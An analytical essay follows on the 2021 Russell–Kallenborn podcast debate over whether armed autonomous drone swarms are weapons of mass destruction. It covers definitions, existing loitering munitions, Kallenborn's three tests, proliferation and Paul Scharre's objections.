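# Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

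## The 2021 conversation and the weapons it was about

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty against weapons that kill people without a human decision, released the podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* on 25 February 2021. In it, Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Kallenborn, an analyst of unconventional weapons, argue that large, armed drone swarms that can pick their own targets count as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a contested category that usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

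Lucas Perry hosted. Emilia Javorsky, who led the Future of Life Institute's advocacy on the subject, recorded an introduction arguing that AI should never kill people on the basis of sensor data, and that if governments cannot agree on this, they are unlikely to manage harder decisions about AI later. The episode also launched a companion website, the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). The institute is a campaigning organisation, and nobody on the programme spoke against restrictions. The conversation was loose, and both guests quoted dates and figures from memory. By the institute's timestamps, the episode runs for about an hour and forty minutes, and the exchange on whether to use the WMD label takes up less than seven minutes. Both guests had made their arguments before, Russell in a film and Kallenborn in a written study.

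### The film and the study

*Slaughterbots* is a film from November 2017, just under eight minutes long. In it, a chief executive on stage demonstrates a new product, a tiny drone with face recognition and an explosive charge, by having it kill a mannequin. According to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017), a notice from Russell's own research centre, CHAI, the film dramatises the danger of such drones being used for assassinations and terrorist attacks.

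Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the film was made because researchers were failing to get the risk across. A very senior Defense Department official had told him, with a straight face, that there was no danger of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell was concerned instead that once a machine takes over the decision to kill, the size of an attack no longer depends on how many people are available to carry it out, and "you can launch as many as you want". He calls this property scalability. He wrote a one-page treatment, little of which survived; the production company came up with the chief executive character, and the institute paid for the film. Every drone on screen is computer-generated, so the film illustrates an argument but gives no evidence that anyone had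 built such a weapon.

Russell and the Future of Life Institute showed the film in Geneva at an event held by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Common Dreams, 2017). Government experts were discussing autonomous weapons at the time under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Some viewers found the film's scenario unrealistic, as Jones (2021) acknowledged in *Special Newsletter* when the institute released a sequel. The institute now calls autonomous weapons in general "slaughterbots".

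Kallenborn was among those who took the film seriously enough to check it. The US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies published the resulting study, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, in May 2020, with a notice that the views in it were the author's own. Kallenborn opens with *Slaughterbots*, gives its audience as more than 70 million views by the end of 2018 (the institute's own figure), quotes Russell's line about launching as many as you want, and asks, "So, is Dr. Russell correct?" Kallenborn's answer is a partial yes, for one kind of swarm and on partly different grounds. Kallenborn thanks Russell, among others, for comments on the draft, so their agreement in the episode is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently, though Kallenborn plainly did not just adopt Russell's reasoning.

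### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

In the episode, Russell's working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon was a weapon that can locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision. He said agreement on this definition was beginning to form at the United Nations and, to some extent, in the United States.

That wording has two important parts that other people leave out, the requirement that targets be human and the reference to supervision. A few minutes later, Perry gave his own short version, a system that selects and engages targets by itself, which doesn't require the targets to be human. Human Rights Watch, writing ahead of treaty talks in December 2016, also put no limit on the kind of target, and asked whether a person has "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. That is a stricter standard for the weapon's owner than supervision, because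 someone who watches a screen and can press a stop button is supervising but may not have meaningful control over any particular shot.

Russell was impatient with the debate over definitions and said there is no right one. Any definition has to be checked for whether it leaves out worrying weapons or includes ones that raise no special concern, and drafting it can become a way to put off the real issue of what to do. Kallenborn only partly agreed. He said states need a shared definition before they can negotiate, and if one party's definition covers attacks on vehicles while another's covers only attacks on people, they will disagree about where the risks are. He also pointed to the landmine, which in a crude sense takes in information and "decides" whom to blow up, but which militaries explicitly exclude from the discussion.

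The rest of the conversation supports Kallenborn's side of this more than Russell's, because several of the weapons they went on to name do not fit the definition Russell had just given. Definitional disputes can still serve as a delaying tactic.

Russell and Kallenborn did agree that the software technique matters little. In Russell's view, how much a weapon does by itself and what it is capable of matter more than whether it runs on neural networks or hand-written rules.

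### What counts as a swarm

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as a set of drones that pursue a common objective and change their behaviour in response to information from one another. This is narrower than the ordinary use of the word, which covers any large group of drones. The drones in a swarm need not be close together, alike, or all in the air. They could be miles apart, with some carrying sensors, some carrying weapons and some serving as decoys.

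Many drones used at once without such communication are "drones en masse". One or more people coordinate them, either live or by programming their movements beforehand. The drones that drew the Olympic rings over the 2018 Winter Games looked like a swarm, but each was following a programmed path. As far as Kallenborn could tell, the 13 home-made drones that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 were also drones en masse. That is the only real-world attack of this kind that the study identifies. It can be hard for an observer to tell drones en masse from a true swarm. In the episode, Kallenborn mentioned a recent Indian army parade with 75 drones and doubted that they were a true swarm.

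The difference has practical consequences. A human controller can direct only so many drones at once, which limits the size and complexity of an attack by drones that don't coordinate with each other. Jamming the links between drones affects only drones that have such links. Anyone can buy several drones and fly them together, but getting them to cooperate is a serious technical problem, especially for groups without state backing.

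"Swarming" also refers to a tactic, much older than drones, in which a force strikes one point from all directions and then disperses or returns. Mongol horse archers fought this way in the 12th and 13th centuries. A drone swarm is well suited to the tactic but does not have to use it.

Kallenborn then distinguishes the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, or AFADS, from the general class. "Fully autonomous" means that the swarm both moves and chooses its targets by itself. In the study, he classes only this kind of swarm as a WMD. An unarmed swarm is not a weapon, and he sees no moral difference between a swarm whose targets are chosen by a person and any other long-range munition.

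### Five systems, and some corrections

The speakers' examples show that real weapons can have some of these properties without the others. Harpy, Harop and Kargu are loitering munitions, which fly around an area searching for a target, then crash into it and explode.

| System | Moves by itself | Chooses its own targets | Armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 gun turret (South Korea) | No | Disputed | Yes |
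| Harpy (Israel) | Yes | Yes, but hunts radars | Yes |
| Harop (Israel) | Yes | Under human control | Yes |
| Kargu quadcopter (Turkey) | Yes | Marketing has changed | Yes |
| Perdix micro-drone (United States) | Yes, as a swarm | Operators set the task | No |

Kallenborn's first example was the SGR-A1, a machine-gun turret in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. The study uses it as an example of a weapon that chooses targets but cannot move. Kallenborn imagines such a turret on the Antarctic sea ice, where it would threaten almost nobody unless it had wheels and could wander into a research station. Whether the SGR-A1 fires on its own is less certain than either the study or the episode suggests. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) gathered reports that the turret can select and shoot an intruder while a nearby operator watches and can switch it off, which is called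 "human on the loop". Its maker, Samsung Techwin, denied this and said that a person must approve the shot, which is "human in the loop". Velez-Green thought the reports were reliable but concluded that nobody could be sure. Even if the reports are right, an operator supervises the turret, so on a strict reading it falls outside Russell's definition.

Russell's leading example has a bigger problem, which is that it combines two weapons. He spoke of "the Israeli Harpy missile also called the Harop", a small aircraft about 11 feet long that could circle for up to six hours, recognise either a radar signal or the look of a tank, and dive on it with 50 pounds of explosive. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes the Harpy as fully autonomous, with the single job of destroying air defences by homing in on their radar emissions. The Harop is a later derivative with a camera.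 FlightGlobal's *Israel special IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* gives it a six-hour endurance and a 51-pound warhead, close to Russell's figures, but a length of about 8 feet and an operator who selects the targets. The current brochure, IAI's *HAROP* (2025), says that the weapon finds and identifies targets and plans its own approach, but that a human stays in the loop for the attack.

Russell had in effect combined the Harpy's autonomy with the Harop's camera, and he said the combination met all the criteria for a lethal autonomous weapon. Neither weapon alone does, at least as IAI describes them. The Harpy attacks without a person's approval but hunts radars, while the Harop can attack a much wider range of targets but under human control. The Mini Harpy, which Russell mentioned only in passing, suits his argument better. It has both a camera and a radar-homing seeker, and IAI offers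 fully autonomous operation as an option. Russell guessed that its wingspan was 18 inches or two feet, which seems too small for a weapon that IAI lists at 50 kilograms.

The mix-up also affects the one lethal strike that Russell cited. He said Azerbaijan had used a version of the weapon to blow up a school bus, "which was claimed to be carrying soldiers". The strike happened during the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. A video showed what looked like a Harop diving behind a hill, followed by an explosion, and Peck (2016), in *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict*, relayed an Armenian statement that it had hit a bus of Armenian volunteers and killed seven. The Jamestown Foundation's *Karabakh a new theater for drone warfare* adds that the volunteers came from the Sisian region and were on their way to the battlefield, and that one of the wounded died later. Another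 account, *Baku used drones not previously known to be in its arsenal* (2016), says that the bus was carrying soldiers and that five or six people died. These accounts put people bound for the front on the bus, while Russell's word "school" suggests something else. If the weapon was a Harop, an operator probably chose the bus. The strike shows what a loitering munition can do to a vehicle full of people, but it is poor evidence that a machine selected them.

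With the Kargu, a Turkish quadcopter from the company STM, Russell was on firmer ground. He said that the advertising openly promised autonomous attack, and marketing text from before the episode supports him: MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) lists an "autonomous and precise hit", and sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) mentions both autonomous and manual modes. The company has since changed its language. STM's *KARGU* now attributes the strike entirely to the operator, while also advertising a swarm capability in which the drones form up, split into groups and share out tasks among themselves. On that description a group of Kargus would be an armed swarm but not an AFADS. An outsider cannot tell from a product page whether the machine changed or only the wording, and Russell would later argue in the same episode that new software is enough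 to turn a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. (He also compared the Kargu to a football. Unfolded, it is about 70 centimetres across and weighs 7.7 kilograms.)

Perdix is the reverse, a real swarm with no weapons. Each drone weighs 290 grams and has a wingspan of about 30 centimetres. The drones share information and have no leader, so the group can adjust when members drop out or join. Their stated use is surveillance. The *Perdix Fact Sheet* from the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon office behind the project, compares the operators to sports coaches. The operators call a "play", such as watching a field, and the drones work out how to run it but cannot switch to a different one.

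Kallenborn recalled that 103 of them had flown from "an F/A-18" in 2015 or 2016, and stressed that engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed them without a huge military programme. The US Department of Defense dates the California test to October 2016 and counts three aircraft. It confirms that students created the original design, but adds that scientists at MIT Lincoln Laboratory began modifying it for military use in 2013 and that the drone was in its sixth generation by the time of the test. Because the swarm had years of professional work behind it, the example is somewhat weaker evidence that others could easily build one.

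None of the five is an AFADS as its maker describes it, and neither speaker claimed to know of one. Russell said he was not aware of any weapons that could fight as a cohesive unit in large numbers, though he thought a crash programme could produce them in under two years. Kallenborn had found in his study no case of a true swarm used in an attack. In early 2021, they were arguing about a weapon whose components existed in separate machines. They discussed what to call it, whether it was worse than the other autonomous weapons that states might build, and which of these weapons governments should restrict first.

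## Whether autonomous swarms meet the tests for a weapon of mass destruction

The United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to these. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), attributes the wording to the Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1948, and the UN library's record of the commission's resolutions (1948) gives the day as 12 August. Kallenborn incorrectly dated the definition to 1946 in his study and to about 1954 in the episode, where he admitted that he could not remember the year.

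The slip does not weaken Kallenborn's argument, and the history supports it. Radiological weapons did not exist in 1948, and in 1990 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs still knew of nobody producing them. So there is a precedent for putting a weapon in the category before anyone has built it, which is what Kallenborn and Russell asked for in 2021.

Franklin Lindsay, one of the commission's US advisers, proposed a different definition. Time's *Armaments* reported that it covered anything able to destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. That defines the category purely by effect. The opposite approach lists types of weapon, as in "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Seth Carus, who studied the history of the term, found 20 definitions within the US government alone, and Kallenborn reduces them to these two kinds or a mixture of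 both.

Definitions that list types of weapon are easy to apply, since it is clear whether a weapon uses a chemical agent, but they give no rule for deciding whether a new weapon belongs on the list. Definitions based on effect are too broad and cover the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and arguably any chemical plant near a town.

Carus regards the UN wording as authoritative. Kallenborn rejects it because chemical and biological weapons include the ricin pellet that killed one man, Georgi Markov, and a handgun would qualify if it only had to match that pellet. This reading seems uncharitable, since the natural comparison is with what such weapons can do at scale. Kallenborn makes the same allowance for swarms when he argues that a tiny swarm does not count against the whole class.

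### What the label would change

Classifying swarms as WMDs would have a narrow direct legal effect. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states from placing nuclear weapons and "other weapons of mass destruction" on the ocean floor or in space, without defining the phrase. If an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS) is a WMD, states may not station one in either place. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) adds that a state determined to do so might abandon the treaty, which would make it easier to put nuclear weapons there too. But neither treaty would restrict a swarm that takes off from land and attacks a city, the case that worries Russell.

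Kallenborn also expects the label to affect decisions about going to war, and cites a 2012 Washington Post poll on the civil war in Syria. Only 17 percent of respondents wanted the United States involved militarily. Support rose to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people, and to 70 percent if it lost control of its chemical weapons stockpile. President Obama declared chemical weapons a "red line" that year but did not strike Syria, as President Trump later did in 2017 and 2018.

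The pollsters asked about chemical weapons by name, so the poll shows that Americans feel strongly about poison gas but gives little indication of how they would react if a government announced that a drone swarm was legally in the same class. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Kallenborn himself writes that whether intervention is justified depends on the scale and target of the attack. An attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might justify it, but an attack by two drones on a military base during an existing war probably would not. Governments could make that judgement without classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

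### Russell's argument from scale

The scalability argument behind *Slaughterbots*, as Russell gave it in the episode, has four steps:

1. A weapon that finds and attacks people by itself doesn't need an operator for each attack.
2. The size of an attack therefore depends on the number of weapons, much as Google can handle twice as many queries by buying twice as many computers.
3. The weapons are small and cheap to mass-produce, so instead of a handful of Kargu quadcopters a buyer could order a couple of hundred thousand.
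4. An attack on that scale could wipe out a city or "an entire ethnic group". Autonomy has produced a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The first step is hard to dispute. Kallenborn reaches the same conclusion from research on drone crews. He argues that a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands of attack drones could not feasibly have an operator for each one, and notes that about a third of the Air Force operators in one RAND focus-group study already showed signs of burnout.

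The second step needs more care, because some existing weapons also scale without a person for each one, as when a small crew fires many missiles at fixed coordinates. But finding and killing individuals scattered among a population has always required many people, and autonomy would remove that requirement. Russell's example of an ethnic group is therefore stronger than his example of a city, which bombers could already destroy in 1945. The third and fourth steps are forecasts about factories and defences, and could be wrong even if the reasoning about operators is right.

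Russell's argument doesn't require the drones to communicate. A hundred thousand machines seeking targets separately would also qualify, so if he is right, the term "weapon of mass destruction" applies well beyond swarms. Kallenborn accepts this, noting that AFADS are only one kind of lethal autonomous weapon and that any such weapon able to cause mass casualties could qualify.

### Kallenborn's three tests

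Kallenborn found no definition satisfactory, so he asked why governments treat weapons of mass destruction separately from other weapons. He found three reasons: how much harm they do, the moral problem that they cannot spare civilians, and the unusual way they kill.

He concludes that swarms can do enough harm to qualify. Chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths, and he argues that a large enough swarm could pass any threshold for harm. He suggests a rough baseline of 1,000 drones, each carrying about as much explosive as a hand grenade, though he wants proper modelling to replace that figure.

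However, enough bombers or rifles would also meet "any threshold," and nobody calls a rifle a WMD. The test distinguishes swarms from ordinary weapons only if a few people can launch the whole attack, so Kallenborn needs Russell's point about operators. His evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge is also weaker than it looks. In the Modern War Institute article, he cites Intel, which went from flying 100 drones at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But light-show drones can follow programmed paths, as those at the Olympics did, which is not swarming by his definition.

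Kallenborn thinks autonomy matters for the second test. Wind can carry a chemical agent into a town, and a nuclear blast is too large to confine to soldiers. He sees no comparable problem with a swarm if people choose its targets. An AFADS has to rely on software to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and he doubts that software can do it. The software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake through rain or smoke, then determine whether the person with the rifle is a soldier or a farmer, and whether a soldier is too badly wounded to be a lawful target. But warships on the open ocean are easier to recognise than fighters in a village, and a swarm that attacked only other drones would put few people at risk.

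In the study, Kallenborn says that AFADS will be indiscriminate "in the near term" and that future technology may change this. In his shorter articles, he calls this inability to discriminate "inherent", a much stronger claim that the study doesn't support. Part of the study's evidence is a 2012 forecast by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought that machines might achieve limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. A forecast that old is a poor guide to what a current system can recognise, though judging who is a lawful target requires much more than recognising a rifle.

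The roboticist Ronald Arkin is more optimistic. By Kallenborn's account, he argues that machines may eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers can. Machines are expendable, so they can hold fire when a target is uncertain. They may have better sensors and combine information faster, they feel no fear or anger, and they may be less prone to confirmation bias. In mixed teams they could also report crimes by human soldiers. Kallenborn answers that freedom from emotion and bias is only useful once a machine has near-human judgement, and that armies won't risk expensive robots as freely as Arkin supposes. He still concedes Arkin's main point, that the problem of telling civilians from combatants may shrink.

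Swarms clearly fail the third test. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons kill by poisoning, disease or radiation, often cause harm long after the attack, and require special defences such as gas masks and vaccines. A drone kills with bullets or explosives. If it carries nerve gas, the gas is the WMD and the drone is a delivery vehicle.

Swarms therefore pass one test, provisionally pass another and fail the third, but Kallenborn never says how many tests a weapon must pass. Presumably it doesn't need to pass all three, because he also says that radiological weapons do not easily cause mass casualties, and most lists of weapons of mass destruction include them anyway. But without a rule for weighing the tests, someone who thinks the method of killing sets these weapons apart could use the same analysis to reach the opposite conclusion.

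### How one mistake could spread

In the episode, Kallenborn added a reason to worry about swarms even when each drone is very accurate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 drones each attack once, with a 0.1 percent chance of picking a wrong target. If the errors are independent, about 10 attacks will go wrong, and more than 20 would be very unusual.

If one drone identifies a type of target and all the others act on that identification, the chance of error is still 0.1 percent and the average is still 10 wrong attacks per launch. But 999 launches in 1,000 go as planned, and in the remaining one all 10,000 drones attack the wrong thing. If a mistake by *any* drone could spread to the rest, a launch would almost certainly end in disaster, because at least one of the 10,000 will almost always be wrong.

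Communication can also reduce errors. If each attack needed three drones to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong target would fall to one in a billion. In practice the errors would not be independent, because the drones would probably run the same software and look through the same smoke. This weakens the protection from cross-checking, and it also means that mass-produced drones could all make the same mistake without communicating. So Kallenborn has identified a real danger, but its severity depends on the design, and some of it applies to any large group of identical autonomous weapons.

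He also mentioned that a swarm could behave badly even if every drone in it read its surroundings correctly. Flocks of birds produce complicated patterns from simple rules, and militaries want swarms partly for that reason. Testing each drone separately would not reveal this kind of failure.

### What happens as targeting improves

Russell and Kallenborn both call autonomous swarms weapons of mass destruction (WMD), but better targeting would affect their arguments differently. If software could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, AFADS would no longer meet Kallenborn's second test, and his case for calling them WMD would largely fail.

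Improvements in the technology would strengthen Russell's case. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expects them to reduce accidental killing of civilians, and that his main concern is deliberate killing. A weapon that can tell people apart can be set to kill only members of one ethnic group. Its owner would then be committing genocide, even though the weapon would be highly discriminating in the technical sense. Kallenborn's test is whether a weapon can spare civilians, so it does not cover owners who do not want to spare them.

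Kallenborn saw part of this. In the episode he warned that precise drones could make chemical and biological weapons attractive again, because one reason armies gave them up was that the agents could drift back onto their own side. But he treated this as a separate danger and did not revise the test. Russell's reasoning is the better guide to a future of accurate machines, but it sets no threshold, so governments can't use it to determine which weapons count as weapons of mass destruction.

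### Objections to the label

Russell said he had met a lot of resistance from people who hold that WMD means CBRN. Kallenborn replied that the UN definition was open-ended from the start. That refutes the claim that the list is closed, but doesn't settle whether swarms belong on it. The UN definition's only criterion for new weapons is destructive effect, with no mention of sparing civilians. A swarm under human control that could do the same damage as an AFADS would therefore also qualify, a conclusion Kallenborn rejects.

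Others would reserve the term for nuclear weapons, or drop it. The etymology entry *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon* includes a note from someone who worked on arms control at the Pentagon in the early 1990s, saying that staff there discouraged the term because nuclear weapons are orders of magnitude more destructive than chemical or biological ones. Kallenborn also thought that nuclear weapons should remain the higher priority, and that a million drones might match the bombs dropped on Japan but never the largest hydrogen bombs. By the death tolls in his study, a million drones would match Hiroshima if they caused roughly one death for every 7 to 11 drones. The number of drones is a more ambitious assumption than that death rate, because the swarm would be almost 10,000 times the size of the one in the Perdix test.

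Six days before the episode came out, he made a more modest comparison in *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a talk for the terrorism research consortium START. He compared swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. A definition that excludes swarms because they are less destructive than a hydrogen bomb would also exclude nerve gas.

Russell argued instead that the purpose of war is to make an opponent do what you want, and that a large swarm could control an area the size of New York by killing a small, selected part of the population and then staying there. The buildings and factories would survive for the attacker to use. This is a good argument that a swarm could be at least as useful to a conqueror as a nuclear weapon, but a weaker one for calling it a weapon of mass destruction, because controlling a city without destroying it is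 not a "destructive effect". Staying there would also be harder than Russell suggested, because small drones depend on batteries and, according to Kallenborn's study, onboard power is the main limit on how long a swarm can last.

Two drones with grenades could technically be an AFADS, but nobody would call them a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions, similar to the firepower scores in war games. States would agree on a score above which a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction. He admits that a limit of 1,000 drones would invite someone to build a swarm of 999. The score also makes swarms unusual among weapons of mass destruction, since a chemical weapon is still a chemical weapon however little agent it contains.

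Viveros Álvarez has since made the legal case for the label in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), likewise excluding small clusters. Viveros Álvarez argues that large swarms are indiscriminate by nature because no operator can meaningfully control thousands of drones and software is too brittle to make up for that. But a lack of human control doesn't by itself make a weapon indiscriminate, since the weapon might still distinguish well between civilians and military targets. Viveros Álvarez also claims, as a point of law, that such weapons would "never" pass the legal review that states must give new weapons, but this is a prediction about software.

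The precedents are also weak. Viveros Álvarez relies on two dissenting opinions at the International Court of Justice. In one, from 1996, Judge Shahabuddeen objected to nuclear weapons because a single use could "kill millions". No swarm that Kallenborn describes could kill close to that many people. Viveros Álvarez is more persuasive about stigma, arguing that states might hesitate to use a weapon labelled a weapon of mass destruction even if the label imposed no immediate restriction.

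The label "weapon of mass destruction" can stigmatize a weapon only while it means something, and critics mainly complain that politicians abuse it. They say that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the term let the US government blur the difference between the chemical and biological weapons it accused Iraq of hiding and nuclear weapons, which are far worse. Kallenborn replies that in the Syrian poll, naming chemical weapons without the broader term was enough to change people's minds, so the broader term cannot be to blame. He also argues that politicians could misuse "CBRN" just as easily. His second point is fair, but the poll does not fully support the first, because the pollsters did not compare the two wordings.

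Kallenborn has not always kept to his own limits, either. The abstract of his later book chapter *Swarming Drones* calls drone swarms in general "new weapons of mass destruction". Read literally, that would include the swarm Israel used in May 2021, which, by Viveros Álvarez's account, located Hamas militants for missiles fired from the ground.

President Trump stretched the term more seriously on 15 December 2025, when he signed an order applying it to illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals. The order, the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), describes the drug as closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic, on the grounds that two milligrams can kill and that someone might use it in a terrorist attack. But it covers the drug as dealers sell it, whether or not anyone intends it as a weapon. The order shows that a president can extend the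 label within the US government by signature, though an executive order cannot change a treaty or the UN definition.

Brookings warned in *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* that the designation could provide a basis for military action abroad, and that a trend of such designations could dilute controls on actual nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This is awkward for Kallenborn, whose first recommendation in 2020 was that the United States and other governments officially declare that AFADS fall under existing WMD treaties. His reasons are much better than the White House's were for fentanyl, but other governments now have more cause to suspect political motives when Washington calls something a WMD.

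## Which autonomous weapons pose the greatest risk

Russell and Kallenborn thought that some autonomous weapons are far more dangerous than others. In the Future of Life Institute episode, each said which weapons worried him most, and their answers only partly overlap.

Russell considered small, mass-produced anti-personnel drones the greatest risk. He expected them to spread widely and thought they would probably be used against civilians, possibly even to commit genocide. He worried less about autonomous tanks and submarines because few organisations could obtain or run them. He had heard that a large military drone can need up to 15 people to launch, maintain and fly it, while a small group can manage one the size of a pizza box.

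Kallenborn thought the greatest risks came from drone swarms and from any autonomous weapon that carries or controls chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons. He worried about swarms partly because one mistake could spread through thousands of drones. He also worried that autonomous systems would make chemical and biological weapons easier to control, which would remove a reason for giving them up when the norm against them already seemed to be weakening. He mentioned the Novichok poisonings in the United Kingdom as an example. If an autonomous system controlled a nuclear weapon, a single error could start a nuclear war and threaten humanity's survival.

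Russell and Kallenborn both place a mass-produced swarm of small armed drones near the top of the risks. Russell would be just as alarmed by a hundred thousand cheap drones that hunt people separately, though Kallenborn wouldn't count them as a swarm. Kallenborn would worry more than Russell about a swarm of robotic tanks and ships. The nuclear case is by far the worst outcome either described, but it depends on decisions by a handful of governments and has little to do with drones.

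The argument about chemical weapons seems weaker. Drones precise enough to make gas controllable would remove one reason for giving it up, but they would also give states less reason to want it, since a state with such drones could kill the same people with explosives without breaking the ban on chemical weapons.

### How far the weapons would spread

Russell compared autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov rifle, of which he said 75 million are in private hands. He had been told in the White House that the United States would never use autonomous weapons to attack civilians, but he thought this missed the point because, if factories make millions of them, they will not stay with well-trained armies. He recalled that first biologists and then Henry Kissinger had made the same argument to President Nixon about biological weapons, which were so cheap that America's enemies would soon have had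 them too.

Kallenborn agreed about simple quadcopters but not about more complex swarms, such as those in which large ground vehicles with artillery work with other advanced machines. These would be much harder to copy. He expected massive swarms operating across land, sea and air to spread to China, Russia, the United States and perhaps middling powers such as Turkey, but probably not to countries like Armenia or Azerbaijan.

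He also doubted that terrorists would master the most advanced weapons, and cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He recalled that it had about a billion dollars and worked with former members of the Russian military. Yet its biological weapons programme was so poor that a member who fell into a vat of supposed botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, came out unharmed.

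Russell replied that Aum had to make its own weapons because no companies sell biological or chemical ones, whereas companies already sell lethal autonomous weapons. This is a good answer to the Aum example but a less complete one about the present market, because going by their makers' current descriptions, none of the three main weapons he named fully meets his own definition.

The Kalashnikov comparison also has limits, because an old rifle still works, while an old drone may have dead batteries and no protection against newer jammers. But software costs nothing to copy, so a buyer with suitable drones could upgrade them cheaply. Russell also made his forecast conditional, telling Harter and Whittell that swarms would spread easily "once major powers initiate mass production".

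Terrorist groups have been slow to take up drones. Remote-controlled aircraft had existed for decades before any showed an interest, and the earliest case Kallenborn could find was again Aum, in 1995. According to Kallenborn's study, Islamic State later carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. But Kallenborn knew of no non-state group that had developed a true swarm.

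Perry asked why someone with an engineering degree couldn't build an autonomous weapon in a garage. Russell answered that he was worried about somebody making 100,000 of them. He didn't think anyone could prevent attacks with tens of homemade weapons, and he expected such attacks to happen. But he said an attack that wiped out a city or an ethnic group would require industrial production, which governments can do something about.

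This distinction makes Russell's position much easier to defend, because he doesn't have to claim that a ban would stop every terrorist. But Russell guessed that even the smaller attacks might be ten times as deadly as a truck bomb that kills 50 to 100 people, which implies 500 to 1,000 deaths.

### The argument with Paul Scharre

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomous weapons, drew a similar line between crude and military-grade weapons in 2017, while attacking Russell's film. Scharre worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and wrote *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He thought *Slaughterbots* was excellent propaganda and a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of the film's four assumptions, which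 in substance are:

1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence against them exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought the film's assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he said that even chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. The film shows larger drones blowing holes in walls to let the small ones through, and Scharre proposed several layers of defence in response. But he accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nobody could keep the underlying technology from them. He also questioned whether a ban would cover the film's drones, since they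 choose their victims quite precisely.

Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They said the historical record contradicts the claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive, and called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

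Scharre published his closing response, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), that February. He observed that people can agree about what is technically feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because that depends heavily on politics and institutions. He pointed to two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with the 13 home-made drones in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy and eventually true swarming, but thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved the term "weapons of mass destruction".

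By the end, the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Both expected terrorists to carry out small attacks with autonomous weapons. They differed mainly on whether these weapons would be produced on a large scale and whether they would leak.

Scharre's third and fourth objections also apply only to terrorists. A government that wanted to kill part of its own population wouldn't need to steal weapons, and Kallenborn's study warns that some states may find swarms attractive for genocide. Even if Scharre is right about terrorists, he hasn't refuted the worst part of Russell's case. His objection about defences applies to governments too, but chicken wire over windows doesn't protect people outdoors.

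In the 2021 episode, Kallenborn said that he hadn't found Scharre's side of the exchange very convincing, though he didn't explain why.

### What defences can do

Kallenborn gives defences considerable weight in his own study. Drawing on Scharre's work, he lists options including lasers, machine guns, high-powered microwaves, jamming, nets and other swarms, and he reports that the Drone Center at Bard College had found 537 counter-drone systems on the market. Some of the listed defences were still in development, and each works only against certain drones. A net, for example, is no use against a ground vehicle.

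The study also describes Loc Pham's model of an attack on a US destroyer. Eight drones, four of them advanced Israeli weapons and four off-the-shelf, overwhelmed the ship's existing defences and would probably score four hits. Available technology such as jamming could significantly reduce the number of hits. The model covers drones used en masse, so it doesn't measure what communication between them would add. It is evidence that cheap drones can threaten a very expensive warship, which is a serious problem for navies but a different one from the mass killing of civilians.

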